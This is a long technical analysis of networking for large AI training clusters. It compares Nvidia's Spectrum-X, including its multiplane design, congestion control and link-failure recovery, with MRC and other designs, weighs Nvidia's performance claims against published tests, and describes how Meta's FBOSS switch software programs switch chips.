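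As a queue fills, adaptive routing first sends new packets elsewhere, then the switch marks packets so that senders slow down, and then PFC pauses the device upstream. If the pauses continue for too long, a PFC watchdog steps in. This is typically a timer in the switch that starts discarding a queue's packets, or ignoring the pauses, once the queue has been stuck for a set time. This loses some packets but keeps a faulty device from freezing a large part of the network. Nvidia leaves spare buffer space so that congestion control has time to deal with a slow receiver before the watchdog wrongly detects a PFC storm.

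MRC's designers, by contrast, turned PFC off. They argued that pauses are hard to combine with packet spraying, because a single flow reaches the last switch over hundreds of paths, and that pauses make one collective's packets wait behind another's. MRC lets switches drop packets and aims to recover quickly. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. A congested switch can also trim a packet, cutting off its data and forwarding the header with priority. The receiver uses the header to detect the congestion immediately and request another copy.

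Both designs work in large clusters, and MRC runs on Nvidia's own cards and switches, so spraying packets at this scale does not require a lossless network. A lossless network makes recovery simpler, but the operator has to manage pauses.

### Dividing the network into planes

In the designs described so far, each card has one link to one network. In a multiplane network, an 800-gigabit card can have four 200-gigabit links, each to a leaf switch in a separate network, or plane. The planes share no switches, and a packet stays in the same plane until it reaches the destination card. Passive optical boxes or special cables at the edge of the network connect each card's fibers to the right planes.

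The main reason to do this is size. Suppose every switch has k ports. In a two-tier, non-blocking network, each leaf switch uses half its ports for cards and the other half for uplinks, one to each spine. Each spine can connect to k leaf switches, so the network can serve at most

k × k/2 = k²/2

cards. Doubling the number of ports on each switch therefore quadruples the size of the network.

A chip's total bandwidth is fixed, but its operator can divide it into fewer fast ports or more slow ones. A chip with 102.4 terabits per second has 128 ports at 800 gigabits or 512 ports at 200 gigabits:

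| Ports on each switch | Planes for an 800-gigabit card | Leaf switches in each plane | Cards on each leaf switch | Cards in the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 at 800 gigabits | 1 | 128 | 64 | 8,192 |
| 512 at 200 gigabits | 4 | 512 | 256 | 131,072 |

Both networks use the same chips, give each card 800 gigabits per second, and have the same number of switches per card. The second serves sixteen times as many cards, so it needs 3,072 switches rather than 192. Each of the larger network's four planes has 512 leaves and 256 spines.

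Alternatively, a single 800-gigabit network with a third tier can connect up to k³/4 cards, or 524,288 with 128-port switches. A non-blocking version needs 5/k switches per card, so connecting 131,072 cards would take 5,120 switches, about 1.7 times as many as the four planes need. This is probably the source of Nvidia's claim that multiplane networks reduce the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. If so, the reduction comes from how the switches are connected and would apply to any maker's chips with the same number of ports. Araujo and colleagues found the same ratio for an MRC network and calculated that it would also need only two-thirds as many optical parts.

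The longest route crosses three switches in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier network, so the two-tier network has shorter delays and fewer places for queues to form. Single failures also do less damage. When one uplink fails, a leaf switch with 64 uplinks loses 1.6 percent of its upward bandwidth. A leaf switch with 256 uplinks in one of four planes loses 0.4 percent, which is about 0.1 percent of the total bandwidth of the cards it serves. If a whole leaf switch fails, its 256 cards stay connected through the other three planes.

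Adding a third tier to each plane lets a network grow beyond 131,072 cards. In an August 2026 blog post, Nvidia gave a limit of 16 million endpoints for that design, far more than any cluster now needs.

### How a card chooses a plane

The simplest way to use four planes is to send a quarter of the packets through each, but then one slow plane slows the whole transfer. In Nvidia's example, one of eight planes loses 20 percent of its capacity. If the card keeps sending equal amounts through all eight, every plane is limited to the damaged plane's rate, and the transfer runs at 80 percent of full speed. If the card sends as much through each plane as it can carry, the transfer runs at 97.5 percent. Nvidia's claimed 1.2-fold advantage is the ratio of these two speeds. However, the comparison is with a card that ignores the state of the planes, and MRC cards also take that state into account.

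Nvidia's card keeps a separate congestion-control record for each plane and each destination, shared by all connections to that destination. Each record contains the rate at which the card may currently send on that plane. For each packet, the card first excludes planes that have failed or whose permitted rate is lower than the card's current sending rate. It then picks the remaining plane with the shortest queue in the card.

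Suppose the card is sending at 150 gigabits per second on each plane:

| Plane | Permitted rate, gigabits per second | Queue in the card, kilobytes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 12 | Eligible |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | Chosen |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | Excluded |
| 4 | 180 | 9 | Eligible |

Plane 3 has the shortest queue, probably because the card has been avoiding congestion further along that plane. The first stage keeps the card from choosing plane 3, which it would do if it compared only its own queues.

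Separate records also help the card locate congestion. If one plane is congested, only that plane's permitted rate falls, and the packets move to the others. If too many GPUs are sending to the same destination, the rates for all four planes fall, and the card slows down because no plane avoids the congestion.

The card can respond to its own queues with the next packet, but it takes longer to detect congestion elsewhere in the network. In one of Nvidia's tests, it took about 335 microseconds to adjust fully to an uneven network. That is short compared with a training step but longer than many individual transfers, which may finish before the card detects the congestion.

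The card appears to software as a single RoCE device, however many planes it uses, so NCCL needs no changes.

### When a link fails

Suppose a GPU is sending at 800 gigabits per second over four planes, and the cable between its card and the leaf switch in plane 2 fails. The card detects this directly and stops using plane 2 for any destination. The three remaining links carry 600 gigabits per second, so a gigabyte now takes 13.3 milliseconds instead of 10. With a single plane, the failure would have broken the connection and stopped the transfer.

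If the broken cable is at the other end, the only sign at the sending card is that its probes to that destination on plane 2 get no replies. After a set number of consecutive timeouts, the card stops using plane 2 for that destination, but it can still use all four planes for the others. Khashab and colleagues put the detection time at a few round trips, or perhaps 100 microseconds in a network like Meta's. Full recovery takes longer, partly because the card has to resend lost packets. Nvidia measured 2.68 milliseconds in a test where one card's link failed.

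One failed link can slow an entire collective, just as any slow link can. In a ring of 256 GPUs with 1,024 links to the leaf switches, one failure removes less than 0.1 percent of the links' total bandwidth. But if communication uses the full bandwidth, the whole ring slows to 75 percent of its normal rate.

Link failures between leaf and spine switches require a different response. The switch at either end of the broken link can stop sending packets over it within hundreds of nanoseconds, but switches further away may keep sending traffic toward it. For example, if the link from spine 1 to leaf C fails, leaf A still has a working uplink to spine 1 with a short queue. Adaptive routing therefore continues to send packets for C through spine 1, which can no longer deliver them directly.

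Nvidia uses weighted adaptive routing for permanent faults. The switches exchange information about remaining capacity through the standard Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and each switch calculates weights for how much of each destination's traffic to send in each direction. In Cumulus Linux, these weights range from 1 to 100, according to Nvidia's *BGP Weighted Equal Cost Multipath*. If spine 1 has 400 gigabits per second of capacity left to leaf C and spine 2 has 800, their weights would be about 33 and 67. The chip uses both the weights and its queue lengths to route each packet. When traffic for C moves to spine 2, the queue toward spine 2 grows, and packets for other destinations tend to move to spine 1.

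The chip applies the weights quickly, but calculating and distributing them is slow. McClure and colleagues found published estimates that updating the routes on all the switches in a data center takes from hundreds of microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. Many collectives can finish in that time. In a multiplane network, the cards can partly make up for the delay by moving traffic to the other planes when packets through the damaged plane run into congestion, which isn't possible in a single-plane network.

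MRC handles these faults without help from routing. The sending card chooses each packet's entire path and stops using a path within tens of microseconds of losing a packet on it. It then probes the path to check whether it is really broken. OpenAI and Microsoft turned off dynamic routing in the switches because they found that it disturbed the balance the cards had already reached. Nvidia also tries to keep control loops from interfering with one another, but it does so by separating them, while MRC gives nearly all the decisions to the card. Nvidia's approach lets a switch react to a growing queue before any signal could reach the sender. MRC has the advantage when the fault is several switches away and the network has only one plane.

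### What the switch can do without Nvidia's cards

A customer who buys only Spectrum switches gets some of these functions:

| Function | What the switch does | What the cards have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive routing | Chooses a port for each packet | Accept packets out of order |
| Avoiding failed links between switches | Stops using its own failed ports and applies weights for distant faults | Nothing |
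| Lossless Ethernet | Sends and obeys pauses | Obey pauses |
| Congestion control | Marks packets | Send probes, respond to marks and set the rate |
| Direct data placement | Nothing | Write each packet to its place in memory |
| Plane load balancing | Nothing | Choose a plane for each packet |

The network operating system has to support the switch's functions too. It turns adaptive routing on and supplies the weights, for instance.

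Any card that handles packets out of order should be able to benefit from a Spectrum switch's adaptive routing, and AMD and Broadcom both make cards that run MRC. But Nvidia's combination of probes, rate control and plane selection is in its own cards. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2025) described the ConnectX-8 card as containing a small Spectrum-X switch with its own load balancing and congestion control. Replacing the card with another company's therefore removes part of Spectrum-X.

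Nvidia's cards may also lose features when connected to another company's switches. When an engineer asked about this on Nvidia's developer forum, the reply was that the card blocks adaptive routing unless it is connected to a Spectrum switch. The engineer answered that a ConnectX-7 had placed out-of-order packets correctly in experiments without one, and asked whether the restriction was technical or only a limit on what Nvidia supports. A forum thread is weak evidence, but it suggests that the hardware can do more than Nvidia officially allows. Nvidia's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* also lists out-of-order placement for cards as old as the ConnectX-5, so the feature is older than Spectrum-X.

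Customers can also keep Nvidia's hardware and replace the transport. Nvidia offers its own transport, Adaptive RDMA, and says that MRC and other custom protocols run on the same cards and switches. A cluster could therefore contain only Nvidia's networking hardware without using the congestion control or the lossless design that Khashab and colleagues describe.

### What Spectrum-6 changes

Spectrum-6's doubled capacity most clearly benefits multiplane networks. Spectrum-4 has 512 ports only if each runs at 100 gigabits per second, so an 800-gigabit card needs eight planes to reach 131,072 GPUs in two tiers. Spectrum-6 has 512 ports at 200 gigabits, so four planes are enough, and the number of switches falls from 6,144 to 3,072. However, a card that loses one link keeps 75 percent of its bandwidth with four planes, compared with 87.5 percent with eight. Dividing Spectrum-6 into 100-gigabit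 ports would not make the network larger, because the chip would still have 512 main ports, and half its capacity would go unused.

According to Nvidia's hardware manual for the Spectrum-6 switches, each chip has a 160-megabyte packet buffer that all its ports share. At the chip's full rate, the buffer holds 12.5 microseconds of traffic, a little over half of Meta's 22-microsecond round trip. Congestion normally affects a few ports, which can use much more than an equal share of the buffer. But if many ports became congested at once, the buffer could fill before the senders slowed down, and the switch would have to rely on PFC.

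Nvidia sells the chip in four switch models. Two use ordinary pluggable optical modules, one with air cooling and one with liquid cooling. The other two have co-packaged optics, where the parts that convert electrical signals to light sit beside the switch chip instead of in modules at the front of the box. This saves power because the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance. Nvidia (2025) said in another Hot Chips presentation that this design needs a quarter as many lasers, and the company has since claimed five times the power efficiency of conventional optics.

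The largest model, the SN6800, contains four Spectrum-6 chips and has 2,048 ports at 200 gigabits per second. Those ports use the full capacity of all four chips and leave none for connecting the chips to one another, so 2,048 is the wrong port count to use in the formula for network size. The box works more like four separate 512-port switches, with internal fibers that distribute the connections among them. This suits a four-plane network, in which each chip could serve a different plane.

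Khashab and colleagues tested Spectrum-X with ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards, but not with the ConnectX-9 that Nvidia pairs with Spectrum-6. Only their ConnectX-8 cluster had more than one plane.

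## What tests of Spectrum-X have measured

Khashab and colleagues have published the most detailed tests of Spectrum-X. Nvidia ran these tests on its own product, using its own switches and cards, so the results are for the full platform. A Meta cluster that combined Spectrum switches with other cards could perform quite differently.

Nvidia used three test clusters:

| Cluster | GPUs | Servers | Cards | Planes | Tiers of switches |
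| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,024 | 128 | ConnectX-7 | 1 | 3 |
| Blackwell | 144 | 36 | ConnectX-7 | 1 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,152 | 288 | ConnectX-8 | 4 | 2 |

The engineers simulated larger networks with Nvidia's NSX simulator, which they regularly check against small clusters. Nvidia's customers run Spectrum-X in clusters that together have over a million GPUs, but the paper's benchmark results all come from the test clusters and the simulator.

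In several tests, the engineers compared Spectrum-X with an ordinary RoCE network that used plain ECMP and DCQCN. They did not report the ordinary network's DCQCN settings or the number of queue pairs per transfer, both of which affected performance in Meta's network.

### Speed under full load

The most demanding speed test used 64 servers of the Hopper cluster. Pairs of GPUs sent data to each other as fast as they could, and the engineers chose the pairs so that all traffic crossed a spine switch. With ordinary Ethernet, the median pair got 300 gigabits per second and some pairs got 25. With Spectrum-X, 99 percent of pairs got at least 377.

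The median pair therefore became at least 25% faster, while the slowest became about fifteen times as fast. The slowest pairs matter most for a collective. Sending a gigabyte takes 320 milliseconds at 25 gigabits per second and 21 milliseconds at 377.

Nvidia describes 377 gigabits per second as 98 percent of the theoretical line rate. That speed is 94 percent of the cards' nominal 400 gigabits per second, so Nvidia must have used a lower maximum of about 385, perhaps after subtracting packet headers.

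The difference was much smaller when an all-to-all ran alone on the network. Ordinary Ethernet peaked at 43 gigabytes per second per GPU and Spectrum-X at 49.3, out of a possible 49.5. For small messages the two performed about equally. An all-to-all has many more flows than the paired test, so ECMP probably spread them more evenly.

Nvidia also measured latency with senders limited to 300 gigabits per second, or 75 percent load. For each pair, it recorded the 99th-percentile latency, which only 1 percent of messages exceeded. This latency was 8 to 9 microseconds with Spectrum-X. With ordinary Ethernet, it was typically about 13 microseconds and reached 22 for some pairs. The paper's introduction puts the 8 to 9 microseconds in the same sentence as the 98 percent line rate, but the two figures come from different loads. In another test on the same cluster at full load, the 99th-percentile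 latency with Spectrum-X was 15 microseconds.

### Competing traffic

Spectrum-X had its largest advantage when two workloads shared the network. In one test, 16 servers ran an all-to-all while 48 others ran another. With ordinary Ethernet, the smaller group got less than 11 gigabytes per second per GPU, a drop of about 80 percent. With Spectrum-X, it lost almost no bandwidth. The paper's summary lists this as a test on the Blackwell cluster, but that cluster has only 36 servers, so Nvidia probably ran it on the Hopper cluster.

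The engineers then trained a stand-in for DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, on 16 servers of the Blackwell cluster. They measured the average training step with and without heavy traffic from 16 other servers:

| Network | Alone | Beside competing traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectrum-X | 667 ms | 668 ms |
| Ordinary Ethernet | 735 ms | 1,180 ms |

Spectrum-X shortened the step by 9 percent when the job ran alone and by 43 percent when it ran alongside competing traffic. The 9 percent figure is probably the better guide to Meta's largest training runs, because McClure and colleagues cite Meta among the operators that run large AI workloads in isolation. But collectives within one job can still compete with each other, so isolating them is useful even on a dedicated cluster.

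In its August 2026 blog post, Nvidia attributed the steady 668 milliseconds partly to Spectrum-X isolating congestion on each plane. But the Blackwell cluster has only one plane, so adaptive routing and congestion control must have produced the result.

The competing traffic in Nvidia's testing also appears to have been continuous. In *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects*, Piarulli, Faltelli and colleagues (2026) used both continuous traffic and bursts of varying lengths, because a burst can end before congestion control reacts. They tested InfiniBand, HPE's Slingshot and Huawei's Ethernet, but not Spectrum-X. A similar test of Spectrum-X would show whether it isolates jobs as well from repeated bursts as from continuous traffic.

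### Broken links

To test permanent faults, Khashab and colleagues disabled 10 percent of the links between leaf and spine switches in part of the Hopper cluster. The bandwidth that 99 percent of pairs reached or exceeded fell by 11 percent, from 378 to 335 gigabits per second, and 99th-percentile latency rose by 7 percent. The drop in bandwidth was close to the smallest possible, since the network had lost a tenth of its capacity. All-to-all bandwidth stayed within 3 to 10 percent of the ideal. Ordinary Ethernet lost more bandwidth than the missing links alone would explain.

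When one of a card's four links temporarily failed on the Blackwell Ultra cluster, throughput fell to zero, then recovered to 75 percent of normal in under 3 milliseconds. A software load balancer took 1.08 seconds, about 400 times as long. However, that load balancer was Nvidia's reference version for NCCL, and Nvidia tested it with a different benchmark. The result shows the benefit of choosing planes in hardware, but the blog post presents it as a comparison with "traditional Ethernet".

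For another comparison, Araujo and colleagues cut links to the same model of card, a ConnectX-8, running MRC and saw an interruption of "less than a second". They wrote that in production, a card and the cards it communicates with typically take a few seconds to adjust fully. Nvidia's transport therefore seems to recover faster from this kind of failure, although nobody has published a test of both under the same conditions.

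Nvidia also broke links while training its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 64 servers of the Blackwell Ultra cluster, where a step normally took 2.95 seconds. Losing a link between a card and its leaf switch cut the card's bandwidth by a quarter but lengthened steps by less than 5 percent. Link failures between leaf and spine switches had almost no effect.

Faults can slow larger jobs more. Araujo and colleagues describe a 50,000-GPU job using MRC in which a faulty optical module repeatedly disconnected links to three servers. The job's throughput fell by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered. Nvidia's training test had only 256 GPUs, and the faults in the two cases were too different to say whether Spectrum-X would have done better.

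To study the effect of scale, Nvidia simulated a single-plane network of 64,000 GPUs in which ten links between switches failed each minute, for ten seconds each. The failures had no visible effect on collectives. This is not very surprising, because on average fewer than two links were down at a time, out of tens of thousands.

Failures at the cards did much more damage in a simulated four-plane network of 256,000 GPUs, which ran 1,024 collectives of 256 GPUs each. Nvidia varied how long a card took to stop using a failed link:

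| Time to adjust | Increase in 99th-percentile completion time |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10 milliseconds | 20 percent |
| 100 milliseconds | 53 percent |
| 300 milliseconds | 260 percent |

Even with fast recovery, the slowest collectives took 20 percent longer because at least one card had lost a quarter of its bandwidth. Slow recovery was far worse, which is Nvidia's main argument for handling recovery in hardware. Nvidia used a very high failure rate that it had seen only a small fraction of the time in real clusters. It also calculated the total from simulations of single collectives, so the result probably leaves out how collectives affect one another.

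### Uneven planes and small messages

Spectrum-X performed worst with short transfers over uneven planes. On the Blackwell Ultra cluster, the engineers removed three-quarters of the uplinks from one leaf switch in each of two planes. They then ran collectives on half the cards and competing traffic on the rest.

Spectrum-X lost little bandwidth with 4-gigabyte messages. In a test where cards under one leaf sent to many others, bandwidth fell from 94.5 to 93.7 gigabytes per second, and in an all-to-all it fell from 92.2 to 89.0. The second drop was 3.5 percent, slightly more than the "<3%" in the paper's summary. With a version of the card that kept one congestion-control record for all four planes, bandwidth fell to 47.3 and 55.9 gigabytes per second, so keeping a separate record for each plane helps.

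For messages below about 4 megabytes, bandwidth fell to as little as 85 percent of normal when one group sent to many and 75 percent in an all-to-all. These transfers finished before the network cards could detect the imbalance, and the cards had to detect it again for each burst because the competing traffic never stopped. For messages of 32 megabytes or more, bandwidth stayed above 97 percent of normal when one group sent to many and above 90 percent in an all-to-all.

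Training can send gradients in large messages, but inference often sends small ones, such as the 128-kilobyte all-reduces that Singhania and colleagues found. On a partly damaged network, Spectrum-X may therefore perform worse for inference than it did in tests with large training transfers.

### Where Nvidia's advertised figures come from

Nvidia (2024) announced the 95 percent figure in a press release about Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs that Elon Musk's company xAI used to train its Grok models. According to the release, Colossus had "maintained 95% data throughput", while standard Ethernet delivers only 60 percent at scale. Nvidia did not define data throughput or explain how either figure was measured. It repeated both figures in its October 2025 announcement about Meta and Oracle, again without describing a measurement method.

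In the paper, Spectrum-X reached 94 percent of the nominal link speed in the paired test and over 99 percent of the possible all-to-all bandwidth. These results make the 95 percent figure for 100,000 GPUs believable, but they cannot confirm it because the tests used at most 1,024 GPUs.

Ordinary Ethernet's results in the paper varied too much for 60 percent to be a general figure. The median pair in the harshest speed test got 75 percent of the nominal link speed, and an all-to-all running alone got 87 percent of the possible bandwidth. The worst pairs and the jobs with competing traffic got far less than 60 percent.

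A figure near 60 percent does follow from plain ECMP in one particular case. Suppose n cards each send one full-speed flow and a leaf switch assigns the flows at random to n uplinks. The expected share of uplinks in use is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which is 66 percent for eight uplinks and approaches 63 percent as n grows. The rest sit idle, so the uplinks can carry at most that share of the traffic. Collisions elsewhere in the network would reduce it further. Nvidia may have obtained its figure some other way, but 60 percent is reasonable for a network where each card sends a single flow and nobody has tuned the routing. Meta's language-model clusters divide each transfer among 16 queue pairs.

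SiliconANGLE's *Meta and Oracle embrace Nvidia's Spectrum-X* (2025) reports Nvidia's claim of 1.6 times higher "networking performance for AI communication" than ordinary Ethernet, but gives no test conditions. The ratio of 95 to 60 is also about 1.6, so this could be the same comparison.

The figure 1.6 also appears in the DeepSeek-V3 test, where it measures how much ordinary Ethernet slowed down when competing traffic started. Spectrum-X was 1.1 times as fast as ordinary Ethernet when the job ran alone and 1.8 times as fast beside competing traffic. A gain of 1.6 times is therefore possible under some conditions, but the paper does not support it as a typical gain in training speed.

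Around the beginning of 2024, Nvidia reported a still larger advantage from tests on its Israel-1 system, with more than four times the effective bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet between pairs of GPUs and less than a quarter of the latency. It also found that ordinary Ethernet's results varied by up to 20 percent from run to run when several workloads shared the network. It did not publish the number of GPUs or the bandwidths. In the later paper, the same kind of test gave ratios from about 1.3 for the median pair to 15 for the slowest, so the result depends greatly on which pairs one compares.

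### What the comparison leaves out

Meta's engineers had already improved on plain ECMP and turned DCQCN off at 400 gigabits, so Meta would probably gain less from Spectrum-X than the paper's comparisons suggest.

Araujo and colleagues tested how much tuning can help, using 64 GPUs with AMD cards and Broadcom switches. In a ring all-reduce, RoCE with one queue pair generally reached only half the possible throughput. Adding queue pairs helped, but with little improvement beyond eight, and MRC still did better than RoCE with 16 queue pairs. In an all-to-all, adding queue pairs did not help, and MRC was faster at every message size. So tuning ECMP can recover part of the lost bandwidth in an all-reduce, but spreading individual packets still has an advantage.

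MRC also performs well on Nvidia hardware. On a cluster with ConnectX-8 cards and Nvidia switches, 42,000 GPUs exchanged large messages with their neighbors at up to 92 gigabytes per second each. That is 92 percent of the cards' nominal speed and about the same as Spectrum-X's 92.2 in the much smaller all-to-all test. Exchanging data with one neighbor is easier than an all-to-all exchange, so the two results do not show which transport is faster.

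Like Spectrum-X, MRC can isolate traffic well. In a test on a 16-server network with Broadcom equipment, seven network cards sent data to one card while another sent data to an otherwise idle card in the same rack. The unrelated transfer lost about 25 percent of its bandwidth when the cards used RoCE with one queue pair and DCQCN, but lost none with MRC.

Scheduled fabrics are another alternative that Nvidia did not test. In these networks, the first switch waits for permission from the last one before sending data. The first switch cuts the packets into small cells and spreads them over all the links, and the last switch reassembles the packets. The cards receive the packets in order, so they can keep using standard RoCE.

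The test lab Tolly compared a scheduled fabric from the Chinese company H3C with ECMP-based RoCE on 64 GPUs. All-to-all bandwidth averaged 37.5 gigabytes per second on the scheduled fabric, 26 percent more than the 29.7 on RoCE. For 2-gigabyte messages, the gain was 107 percent. Spectrum-X gained about 15 percent over ordinary Ethernet in Nvidia's all-to-all test, but the hardware and tests were different, so these results don't show that H3C's network is faster. Several designs beat plain ECMP, and customers need direct comparisons to choose between them.

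### Load balancing in simulation

McClure and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by simulating seven ways to spread traffic, including a model of Spectrum-X's adaptive routing. They are affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, the Technion, the International Computer Science Institute and Nvidia, but their results do not favor Spectrum-X in particular.

The simulated network had three tiers, 128 nodes and 800-gigabit links. The first simulations assumed ideal sending rates and perfect recovery from lost packets, to isolate the effect of load balancing. Completion times were compared with the theoretical minimum for two traffic patterns, an all-to-all and one in which each node sends to one other.

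Without failures, every method that spread individual packets finished the all-to-all within 1 percent of the minimum time. Whether the switch or the sending card chose the paths made little difference, as did whether they took congestion into account. Even a switch that simply rotated packets among its ports did about as well as the model of Spectrum-X. Splitting each flow into four parts, which resembles Meta's use of several queue pairs, did worse. These results support the idea that Spectrum switches could improve on Meta's tuned ECMP if the cards accept packets out of order.

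When 1 percent of links were broken and the network did not reroute before the collective ended, the best results came from having the sending card choose paths using congestion signals. Switches did worse at choosing paths because they kept sending packets toward distant broken links. The switch-based method did equally well in the all-to-all only if the network updated its routes within about ten round trips, or roughly 60 microseconds in the simulation. In the one-to-one pattern, it needed an update in fewer than two round trips. The published estimates of update times in real data centers are all longer.

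This result probably understates Spectrum-X's performance. The simulation applied the same delay to the switch next to a broken link, although in Nvidia's design that switch reacts almost at once. It also had only one plane. Once the routes were up to date, the two methods performed about equally. With very small switch buffers, the switch-based method did better in the one-to-one pattern, probably because it controls queue lengths more directly.

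The researchers also simulated part of Llama 3 training on 1,024 GPUs, this time with realistic congestion control and loss recovery. The model of Spectrum-X and the card-based method had similar delays. For the 405-billion-parameter version, their own method, Ofan, reduced the excess over the minimum completion time by a factor of 52. This suggests that Spectrum-X's routing could still be improved.

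### Tests by outsiders and results from Meta

Independent tests of Spectrum-X are rare. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, included it in a comparison of AMD and Nvidia training systems. The comparison came out before Nvidia published its results for the four-plane design.

Competitors have since published their own comparisons. Cisco compared its Silicon One switches with Nvidia's, using SemiAnalysis data for Nvidia, and acknowledged that it did not know how SemiAnalysis had run the tests.

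DriveNets, which sells a scheduled fabric, published a table of all-reduce results that includes Spectrum-X. For 128-megabyte messages, the table lists 140 gigabytes per second for ordinary Ethernet, 225 for Spectrum-X and 242 for DriveNets' own network. The Spectrum-X figure is 1.6 times the ordinary Ethernet figure, the same ratio that Nvidia claims. But the cluster DriveNets describes uses Broadcom switch chips, so the Spectrum-X results must have come from another system. The table is therefore weak evidence for either company's claims.

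Meta does not appear to have published performance figures for Spectrum switches in its own clusters. When Nvidia announced that Meta was adopting Spectrum-X, it quoted the throughput of "the world's largest AI supercomputer", a phrase it had used for Colossus a year earlier. The most useful test for Meta would compare adaptive routing on a Minipack3N running FBOSS with Meta's tuned ECMP, using the same cards and the same training job.

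## How FBOSS runs a switch and takes in a new chip

When a switch powers on, its chip's tables are empty and its ports are off. FBOSS, the network operating system on Meta's switches, brings the switch into service and keeps the tables correct as links fail and engineers change the configuration. Meta can therefore use a Spectrum chip's feature only if FBOSS can turn it on and control it.

### Why Facebook wrote its own

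Facebook, as Meta was then called, started writing switch software around 2013, when most companies bought a switch and its software together. *FBOSS* (Choi, Burkov and colleagues, 2018) explains that a vendor's software contains every feature any customer has requested, and that the code Facebook never used still added bugs and security holes. Vendors also worked first on what most customers wanted. One vendor added IPv6 forwarding quickly, but the detailed IPv6 monitoring Facebook needed came to the market more than four years after Facebook's engineers had written their own.

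Facebook's engineers decided to run a switch like a server. They installed the same version of Linux on its processor as on the company's servers so that they could use the same tools. They put the first version of FBOSS into production without many features that network engineers considered essential, watched what broke and added only what was missing. By January 2018 FBOSS had about 116,000 lines of code, and the number of switches running it had grown more than thirtyfold in two years.

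### Frequent releases and the outages they caused

Switch vendors usually released new software every 6 to 12 months, while Facebook released FBOSS about once a month. New code went automatically to one or two working switches of each type, and the deployment software restored the old version if those switches or their neighbors failed. Once a day, the latest version to pass this test went to 10 to 20 switches of each type, which exposed problems that take longer to appear, such as memory leaks. An operator then installed it on all switches over about a day, and the installation stopped if more than about 0.5 percent of them failed.

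Faulty software caused about 60 percent of switch outages in one month of Facebook's records, compared with about 51 percent in an earlier study of data-center devices. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that whole-switch outages were also more frequent than in conventional networks. They accepted this because they wanted the network as a whole to be reliable, even if individual switches were not.

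Each rack had only one switch, however, so an update had to leave its servers connected. FBOSS uses a chip feature called warm boot, which lets the software restart while the chip keeps forwarding packets with its existing tables. Neighboring switches wait only a limited time for the software to return. In one release, a security library shared by many Facebook programs delayed the restart past that limit on a small fraction of switches, causing outages. Ordinary servers could tolerate the delay, so Facebook had not been monitoring for it.

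A worse problem appeared in the first months. Groups of rack switches had precomputed backup routes through one another, and FBOSS did not remove failed routes correctly. When one switch failed, packets circulated between the backup switches and the layer above until they reached the 255-hop limit. The chips passed every expired packet to the switches' processors, which fell so far behind that they stopped handling the routing messages that would have ended the loop. Facebook had left out control-plane policing, which limits how many packets the chip sends to the processor, and had to add it.

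Reusing server software also created circular dependencies. At first, Facebook launched FBOSS with its standard scheduling software, which needed a working network to run, so in some failures the network could not come back up. Meta's *Open networking advances with Wedge and FBOSS* describes a similar deadlock involving the routing software. The engineers now check that nothing FBOSS depends on also depends on FBOSS.

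### From the routing software to the chip

A route passes through several programs before it reaches the chip:

| Layer | What it does | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing software | Exchanges routes with other switches | Meta |
| Software agent | Stores the state of the switch and works out changes | Meta |
| Hardware agent | Turns the changes into SAI calls | Meta |
| SAI library | Translates SAI calls into the chip maker's own commands | Chip maker |
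| Software development kit (SDK) | Programs the chip | Chip maker |
| Chip | Forwards packets | Chip maker |

Meta's data centers use BGP for routing. According to *Running BGP in Data Centers at Scale*, BGP works well there only if engineers design its use together with the network's layout, configuration and switch software. The routing program is separate from the FBOSS agent and sends it routes through Thrift, Meta's system for calls between programs. According to Meta's *Facebook Open Switching System (FBOSS)*, Meta left the routing program out of the first public version of FBOSS because it was too specific to the company. That version included a small script for adding routes by hand, and outsiders could adapt other routing software to the same interface.

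The software agent stores the switch's ports, routes, neighbors and settings in a tree. To change one route, it copies that route's entry and everything above it up to the root, and the new tree shares all the other branches with the old one. Meanwhile, other parts of the program can keep reading the old tree without waiting. The software agent then compares the two trees, and the hardware agent receives only the difference, which Meta's *FBOSS Agent Software Architecture* calls a state delta.

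In 2018 the agent was one large program, and Choi and colleagues planned to split it. The software and hardware agents can now run as separate processes, and one software agent can manage several hardware agents in a switch with more than one chip.

In 2018, a central system generated each FBOSS switch's settings, and the agent had to restart for any change. The lack of a full command line made it hard to debug a switch by hand. Navigara's *fboss* (2026), a third-party page that tracks work on the public code, lists a March 2026 change that lets an operator edit settings in a session, compare them with the live ones, apply them and later return to an earlier version.

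Separate services manage the rest of the hardware. Meta's *FBOSS SW Architecture* lists one each for optical modules, front-panel lights, sensors (temperature and power), and fans. Another, the platform manager, sets up the devices on the circuit board. The services share data through a database on the switch, so the fan service, for example, can subscribe to temperature readings. The optics code was originally part of the agent, but Facebook moved it out because every update to it meant restarting the agent.

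### When a link fails

Suppose leaf switches A and C each have one link to each of eight spine switches, and the link between spine 3 and leaf C breaks. All of leaf A's own links still work, so its chip does not detect the fault. Leaf A stops using the broken path as follows:

1. The chip in spine 3 loses the signal on the port to leaf C. The hardware agent there receives the event through SAI and passes it to the software agent, which marks the port as down.
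2. Spine 3's BGP session with leaf C ends. Spine 3 has no other route to C, so its routing software withdraws the one it had advertised to leaf A.
3. The routing software on leaf A now has seven paths to C and sends the new list to its own agent.
4. The agent builds a new state tree in which the route to C has seven next hops instead of eight. The state delta contains that one change.
5. The hardware agent makes the SAI calls. It can create a group of seven next hops, point the route to C at it, and then delete the old group if no other route uses it. In this order, the chip always has a route to C.
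6. The chip maker's library translates the calls into its own commands, and its SDK writes the new entries into the chip's tables.

Suppose the update takes 10 milliseconds, which is within the range of estimates McClure and colleagues cited, and leaf A is sending 800 gigabits per second to C, spread evenly over its uplinks. In that time, leaf A sends about 125 megabytes, or 30,500 packets of 4,096 bytes, to spine 3, which can't deliver them.

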